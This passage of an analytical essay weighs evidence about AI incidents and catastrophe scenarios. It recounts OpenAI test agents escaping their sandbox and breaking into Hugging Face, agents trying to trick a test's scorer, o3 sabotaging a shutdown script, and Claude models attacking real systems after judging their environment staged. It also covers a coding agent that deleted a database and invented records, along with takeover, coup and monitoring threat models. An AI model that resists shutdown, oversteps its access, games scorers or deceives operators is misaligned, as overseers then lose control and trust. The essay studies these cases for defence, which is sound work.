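US intelligence agencies repeated the judgement in their annual threat assessment of March 2025. The following month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning, but China has publicly denied responsibility. In February 2026 Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, reported that the group was still active in American infrastructure.

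If the report is accurate, the remarks in Geneva are better evidence of who was responsible than of what China will do. A government might issue such a warning whether it means to cut off water supplies in a war or only hopes the threat will discourage American involvement. The Chinese leadership may not have decided whether it would carry out the threat.

The agencies predicted what the group might do in a crisis, so quiet years without a crisis are little evidence for or against their prediction.

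### Hugging Face, 2026

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considers two kinds of model that might have powered the agents. One is a "jailbroken" hosted model, meaning a model that a company runs for its customers and that a user has tricked into ignoring its restrictions. The other is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions.

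Five days later OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability internally and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The timeline below draws mainly on OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team notices agents communicating and using the internet without permission | |
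| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to a security test and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that someone or something has taken control of an internal system, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | |
| 11 to 13 July | | Agents break into its systems |
| 16 July | | Announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is safe | |
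| 19 July | Another alert, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company | Replies that it has already revoked two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

### A source that nobody had listed

Hugging Face's two possibilities were both reasonable, and the company never claimed they were the only ones. They concerned which model had been used, but not who had been running it or whether anyone had wanted the attack. The announcement referred to an "attacker", and the company reported the intrusion to the police. It later turned out that the model's own developer had loosened the restrictions, and that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

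Hugging Face noticed that the agents seemed to be using software built for security research. This clue pointed in the right direction, because a test at an AI company would explain it, but criminals can use research software too. An analyst who had divided all the probability between a jailbroken model and an open-weight one could only have used the clue to choose between them. If the analyst had given even a small probability to "none of these", the clue could have raised it.

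Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta, two other AI developers, disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Given these precedents, the next victim of an intrusion has less excuse for overlooking a runaway AI test as a possible cause.

### A test that is supposed to attack

In the ExploitGym test, AI agents are supposed to exploit flaws in software, so activity that looks like an attack is normal. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the 27 June alert to the test, so they knew who was responsible, but they still had to judge whether the agents were staying within bounds.

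When an AI agent is assigned practice software to attack in a test, the attacks alone don't show whether it is obeying the test's limits, since it will attack something either way. Its choice of target is far more informative. If the test is supposed to run without internet access, a single connection to an outside system is better evidence of trouble than a thousand attacks on the practice software.

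Some of this better evidence already existed. A team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The staff who handled the June alert also found that agents were using an internal system in a way nobody had intended, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Judging that decision fairly would mean considering how many similar alerts had proved harmless. But stopping a test doesn't require proof that it has gone wrong. If a pause would do far less harm than a breach, even a small chance of a breach justifies pausing.

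Hugging Face had a similar problem when it asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack. The models' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Both might submit the same commands, and the filters had too little information about who was asking and why. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

The agents' motive was also not obvious from their actions. OpenAI first said that they wanted the test's solutions, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they most often joined the attack to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer.

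### Evidence in two places

Hugging Face had records of the attack but did not know where it came from. OpenAI had records of the agents, but it was unaware for about a week that they had broken into Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July but missed the connection because OpenAI asked only about the safety of its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI then realised that both companies had been investigating the same incident.

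The match was strong evidence but not quite proof, since two unrelated hackers can steal the same credential. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. Two separate incidents were very unlikely to share all of these details.

The evidence was also split between teams within OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had seen signs of the agents' unauthorised communication in May, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July either did not know about the communication or did not grasp its importance. They dealt with the damage to one system and allowed the tests to resume.

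In The Dalles, too, the decisive evidence came from the side that had caused the harm. The poisoners had reason to hide it, but OpenAI could have looked for it as soon as Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A company that runs hacking tests can search its own records whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified AI agents. Victims can make that search more precise by sharing details such as account names and server addresses, and sharing them privately avoids revealing to an attacker what the victims have found.

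## Scenarios of catastrophe from AI

OpenAI and Hugging Face could work out what had happened because the intrusion was over and both companies had kept records. Scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe are harder to study. None has happened, so researchers cannot count how often a warning sign appeared before each kind, and some of these catastrophes might leave nobody able to investigate.

### Four scenarios

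In the best-known scenario, misaligned AI takes over. Companies build AI systems that outperform people at most work, and at least one system pursues goals that nobody intended. It cooperates while that serves its goals, then takes control once it can. A common reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with many goals.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the second scenario, in which people seize power using AI that does what they tell it. Coups have needed many people to cooperate, so soldiers or officials can stop one by refusing to take part. If AI systems could do their work, the head of a government or an AI company might need very few helpers. Developers could also build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appeared to serve everyone but obeyed one person.

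*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI plotting against people. Economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people could slowly lose influence even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

The fourth scenario is not a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. They expect people to have time to stay in control, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Accidents and harmful uses would still occur.

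All four scenarios begin with AI becoming more capable, companies using it for more of their work, and people checking less of what it does.

| Scenario | First event likely to set it apart | What could hide that event |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | An AI system secretly works against everyone, including its developers | It behaves well whenever someone may be watching |
| Seizure of power by people | A few leaders gain sole control of powerful AI, or give it a secret loyalty | They say that security requires secrecy |
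| Gradual loss of influence | Institutions work well but respond less and less to what people want | Each year's change is small |
| Slow diffusion | Very capable AI has existed for years, and people still do and oversee most important work | Early on, the other three look the same |

A takeover by misaligned AI and a seizure of power by people using AI could look alike for a long time. An AI that secretly served its company's chief executive and one that secretly pursued its own goals would both pass safety tests and hide their plans. If staff caught a model lying to them, they would have reason to suspect a hidden goal but could hardly tell whose it was. Records of the model's training could be more informative, because a person who wanted the model to be secretly loyal would have had to train it that way, but that person might also have deleted the records.

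Gradual loss of influence and slow diffusion are hard to tell apart even if nobody is hiding anything, because a rise in the share of work done by AI fits both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages. If a government came to depend on such taxes and then began to ignore its voters, that would be some evidence of gradual loss of influence. But governments have ignored voters for many other reasons, so observers would need to see the pattern in several countries.

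One scenario can also turn into another. People who seize power with AI may later lose control of the AI, and a society that has slowly handed its institutions to AI would be easier for a misaligned system to take over.

Earlier comparisons mostly covered variants of the first scenario. In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared takeover stories by how suddenly AI improved, whether one system or many took over, and what kind of misalignment caused the takeover. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind sorted the literature by the technical cause of misalignment and by how misalignment led to catastrophe. These classifications help researchers who want to prevent a takeover, but they are less useful for recognising one, because two technical causes can produce the same behaviour.

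### One opening with two endings

AI 2027 is a detailed story about the near future that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, describing themselves as highly uncertain. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but gives observers something to check.

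In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027. Its researchers then find inconclusive evidence that their newest model is working against them, and a small committee of company leaders and officials must decide how to respond. In one ending, the committee carries on with the model, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and replaces the model with ones that people can oversee. The second ending prevents an AI takeover but leaves enormous power with a few people, the situation that worries Davidson and colleagues.

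The endings diverge at the committee's decision, so events in 2025 or 2026 can test the opening but cannot show which ending will follow.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had predicted, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean of all 15 measurable predictions is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. AI Futures Project prefers this method because it considers computing power less informative than what AI can do with it.

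In the story, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A revised estimate, which allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, is between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

These grades measure how closely events kept to a timetable. Whether a result favours AI 2027 over slow diffusion also depends on how likely that result was if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but their essay has no matching forecasts for 2025. The table's last column can therefore only be a rough judgement.

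| Prediction for 2025 | Result | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Slow diffusion, very slightly |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which forecast one uses | Neither clearly |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI | AI 2027, modestly |
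| A leading company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October | Neither clearly |
| AI speeds up research on AI software | Behind schedule | Slow diffusion, modestly |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on schedule | Neither |
| AI personal assistants struggle to find many users | Correct | Neither |

The most striking miss was on the coding test, where scores rose 2.5 points from 72% when the authors expected a rise of 13. But test scores are a poor way to tell the two views apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person may expect powerful AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on tests, because they think the tests are a poor measure of real work.

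AI 2027 correctly predicted that personal assistants would be unreliable and have few users, but people who expect slow diffusion would have predicted the same, so the result doesn't favor its scenario over theirs.

Revenue is the best evidence for AI 2027 in the table, because customers have to adopt a product before they pay for it, and slow adoption is central to the rival view. One of the scenario's authors said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue later moved further ahead of the forecast. But a few industries could spend heavily on AI while most of the economy changed little.

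The speed-up of AI research, called uplift, bears most directly on the dispute because the story depends on AI that improves AI. It is also hard to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. Technical staff at Anthropic later gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. The authors gave themselves a low grade mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the uplift at the start of 2025, so the grade is weaker evidence of slow growth than it seems.

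These results don't help much in telling the catastrophes apart. A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can yet grade AI 2027's claims about alignment the way they can grade its claims about revenue. The timetable could be exactly right even if the AI is obedient and a few people use it to take power.

### What the rival camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen set out the views they share with Narayanan and Kapoor.

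Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Seeing AI do well on tests but fail to book flights would therefore reveal little about which side is right.

They also agreed that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They meant AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", with median dates ranging from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon.

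Two camps can both call an event unlikely and still give it very different probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that one side puts the chance of strong AGI before 2029 at 45% and the other at 5%. Its arrival by then would multiply the odds that the first side is right by nine, while its absence would multiply the odds that the second side is right by only about 1.7.

An earlier sign might come from AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the camps disagree most about whether AI will soon enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside obstacles to hold back such a loop, but they have conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if one occurs.

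In both AI 2027 and the slow-diffusion view, AI does a growing share of research. AI 2027 implies that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does most of the work in a laboratory, while the slow-diffusion view implies that progress will then run into another obstacle. To tell the two scenarios apart, observers would need to track the rate of progress as well as the share of work that AI does.

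*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some experts see today's use of AI in research as the start of full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of software tools. The two views rest on different assumptions about how research works, so CSET warns that new data may not resolve the dispute and that an explosion in AI ability may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

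Much of the relevant evidence also lies inside companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that they track how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes on computers instead of staff, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. The last measure is valuable because it concerns control as well as speed, but automation could make that data harder to collect. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if companies hand most of their research to AI agents, they may find it harder to identify accidents, misuse and misalignment.

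The two camps jointly recommended that nobody give current AI autonomous control over critical systems, that developers treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that independent auditors examine new models. These measures make sense in both futures. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen doubt the measures would be enough against superhuman AI, which they expect to defeat any controls unless researchers have solved alignment first.

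### Does it matter who is in charge?

If misuse and misalignment look alike, defenders may not need to tell them apart. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his earlier research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the distinction. When AI systems were simple tools, a person misusing one had to carry out most of the steps, but a person misusing an autonomous agent may only have to give it an order. After that, Ngo argued, the agent's behaviour will look much the same whether it is following a bad order or a bad goal of its own.

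He added that the two problems often need the same defences. A company needs much the same tools to monitor its AI for misaligned behaviour as it does to monitor users. A misaligned AI that behaves well until some future moment resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes it misbehave when it receives a certain input. Researchers looking for either have to find the rare inputs that would change the system's behaviour.

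Ngo thought the size and position of a threat mattered more than whether it was misuse or misalignment. A terrorist with a biological weapon and a government with one are both cases of misuse, but restricting access to AI models may stop only the terrorist. A misaligned AI on one private server is a different problem from one that runs throughout an army. He proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, and thought defenders usually don't need to know who leads it.

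His argument is strongest for defences built in advance. It is weaker once an attack has begun, because how to stop the attack then depends on who is leading it. Arresting a criminal may stop an agent that was waiting for the criminal's orders. If the agent was acting on its own, the arrest won't stop it, and every other copy of the same model becomes suspect.

### A cyberattack with no known source

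RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise that casts some doubt on Ngo's argument. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs, starting in spring 2025, each with different participants. Players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each run lasted about two hours and needed no preparation.

In the first turn of the game, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were similar attacks around the world. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide. The agents were now taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

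The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected source | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

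The players considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in closing down networks. In every run, some players therefore wanted the government to invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted a way to tell whether such an attack was deliberate or accidental.

This counts against dropping all questions about who is in charge, but it supports part of Ngo's argument. Terrorists who misuse AI and agents that act alone are usually put in separate categories, yet both led the players towards cooperation with China. The players' response changed most between two kinds of misuse, by terrorists and by a rival state, which fits Ngo's view that the type of actor matters more than whether a human gives the orders.

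The players also identified "no-regret" responses, which they would want whatever the source. These included stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials in a real crisis could take these steps first and delay any that could make later cooperation impossible, such as an attack on Chinese forces.

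The exercise is better evidence about what officials would want than about what would work. The players never had to identify the attacker from clues, because the organisers announced who it was. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials or staff. The third run had only one of these and 11 analysts, nine of whom were junior. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government.

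### Seven indicators of lost control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to apply military warning methods to AI. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far outside its limits that its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators that a system may be moving towards that state.

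The table compares each indicator with two rival explanations, an ordinary error and deliberate misuse by a person.

| Indicator | Could an error look the same? | Could misuse look the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: hiding misaligned aims while seeming to comply | Yes, if the only sign is missing or inconsistent reasoning | Yes, if someone built in a secret loyalty |
| Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people | Yes, if training rewarded pleasing users | Yes, as in fraud |
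| Deception: creating false beliefs | Yes, since models also state falsehoods by mistake | Yes |
| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown or correction | Yes, if instructions conflict | Yes, since intruders protect their access |
| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Yes, if someone set the limits badly | Yes, since most hacking involves it |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | It is itself a kind of error | Unlikely |
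| Drift: gradual weakening of alignment | Yes | Sometimes, if users feed it harmful examples |

Scheming would be the best evidence against ordinary error, since mistakes do not usually involve concealment. But observers cannot see a hidden aim directly and have to infer scheming from signs that also have more mundane explanations. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is easier to detect because network records can show it clearly, but a human hacker would leave much the same records. Goal misgeneralisation helps to rule out misuse, because nobody asked for the result.

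The definition of loss of control suggests a more direct test, trying to stop the system. A simple error should end once operators correct it, and misuse should end once the person responsible loses access. If the activity continues after both steps, loss of control becomes much more likely. In the institute's scheme, corrective measures fail only at the highest warning level. Operators could look for such failures much earlier by regularly interrupting systems that are working normally and checking that they stop.

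Some of the institute's examples fit ordinary explanations well. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an analysis that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written computer files, and they class the flaws as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers also write insecure code, so the flaws are weak evidence that people are losing control of AI.

In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 false user records and wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The false records look like concealment, but the claim about restoring the data may have been a mistake. Investigators could learn more by running the same model many times in a copy of the system to see whether it invents records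 only when there is something to hide.

The warning levels run from 0 to 5, and they mainly measure how widespread and harmful the behaviour has become.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across real incidents, or two or more indicators together |
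| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed and harm is large |

A group of criminals using AI agents in many countries could raise an incident from Level 2 towards Level 4 on the scale while keeping perfect control of the agents. The levels may help officials judge how urgent a problem is, but they would need other evidence to decide what kind of problem it is.

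Counting indicators also mistakenly treats related evidence as independent. For example, an agent that lies to someone to get a password shows deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition in a single act.

The Institute for Security and Technology had difficulty telling apart threat scenarios that begin alike when it applied its own scheme in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The commentary covers several incidents from the summer of 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion. In the incident the institute considers most worrying, an AI agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

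The commentary finds three indicators in that case but rates the incidents at Level 2. Read literally, the scheme puts two indicators in the same system at Level 3 and lists three in one case among the signs of Level 4. The lower rating has some justification, since the agent was taking part in a test and no harm appears to have followed. But if a scale's designers can reasonably place the same event at different levels, others will find the scale hard to use consistently.

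The commentary's judgement that the agents seemed focused on finishing their tasks, and not on any broader goal, is more informative than the number. All the incidents also involved weakened safety filters, a route to the internet and no real-time monitoring. This is some evidence against the scenario in which an AI pursues a long-term plan of its own, but it is less reassuring about the damage a narrowly focused agent could do.

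### Rival explanations of one model's behaviour

Researchers who study a single model can repeat events with one detail changed, which a government in a crisis cannot do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a simple case in which researchers trained an AI to play a video game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. The AI reliably reached the coin, which was equally consistent with two goals, getting coins and moving right. When the researchers put the coin in the middle, so that the two goals led to different places, the AI ran past it to the right-hand end.

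Shutdown tests can leave the reason for a model's behaviour unclear. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a task and arranged for a script to shut down their computer before they could finish. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. The model may have been trying to preserve itself, or it may have received conflicting instructions, to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, and guessed wrongly which mattered more.

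Researchers at Google DeepMind examined this second possibility in a study published the same year. They read the models' written reasoning, then rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. The models they tested stopped resisting, which suggested that the resistance came more from confusion than from a wish to survive.

The new, clear instructions helped distinguish self-preservation from confusion. Suppose a self-preserving model would sabotage the script in 80% of runs under either set of instructions, while a confused model would do so in 80% of runs under unclear instructions but only 5% under clear ones. Sabotage under unclear instructions then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it favours neither explanation, however often it happens. Under clear instructions, one run without sabotage favours confusion by almost five to one, and one run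 with sabotage favours self-preservation by 16 to one.

In Palisade's own follow-up, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that clearer instructions reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models, so confusion may not explain every case. The remaining cases need not be self-preservation either, because training may have given a model a habit of finishing tasks strong enough to override a clear order. Researchers could separate these two explanations by announcing the shutdown after the task is complete. If the habit were the only cause, the model would then have no reason to resist.

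Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in September 2025 that models often recognised that they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to act covertly. An instruction that stresses shutdown may reveal what the test is about. A model that then complies may have understood the instruction better or realised that it was being watched.

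The same problem arises outside planned experiments. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, a model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this was "not okay", but it then decided the environment was staged and went ahead.

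The model may sincerely have believed what it had been told, or it may have settled on the belief that allowed it to finish. Its written reasoning cannot show which happened, since such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Anthropic could rerun the exercise in a sealed copy of the network and vary how strongly the evidence suggests that the targets are real. A model that was merely misinformed should stop as that evidence becomes overwhelming. The Institute for Security and Technology asks AI companies to publish the exact instructions used in such tests, so that outsiders can tell whether a model's behaviour was its own or the result of badly written limits.

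*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and credited the animals with more human-like understanding than the evidence supported. Summerfield and his colleagues saw similar habits in studies of scheming, and recommended clear hypotheses, proper control conditions and less language that assumes a model has human motives.

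Their advice concerns what researchers may conclude, and it does not make the behaviour safe. An operator should disconnect an agent that disables its shutdown script before finding out why. The explanation matters when the operator decides whether to switch the agent back on. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that was confused, but a model that resists shutdown for its own ends may learn to resist less visibly.
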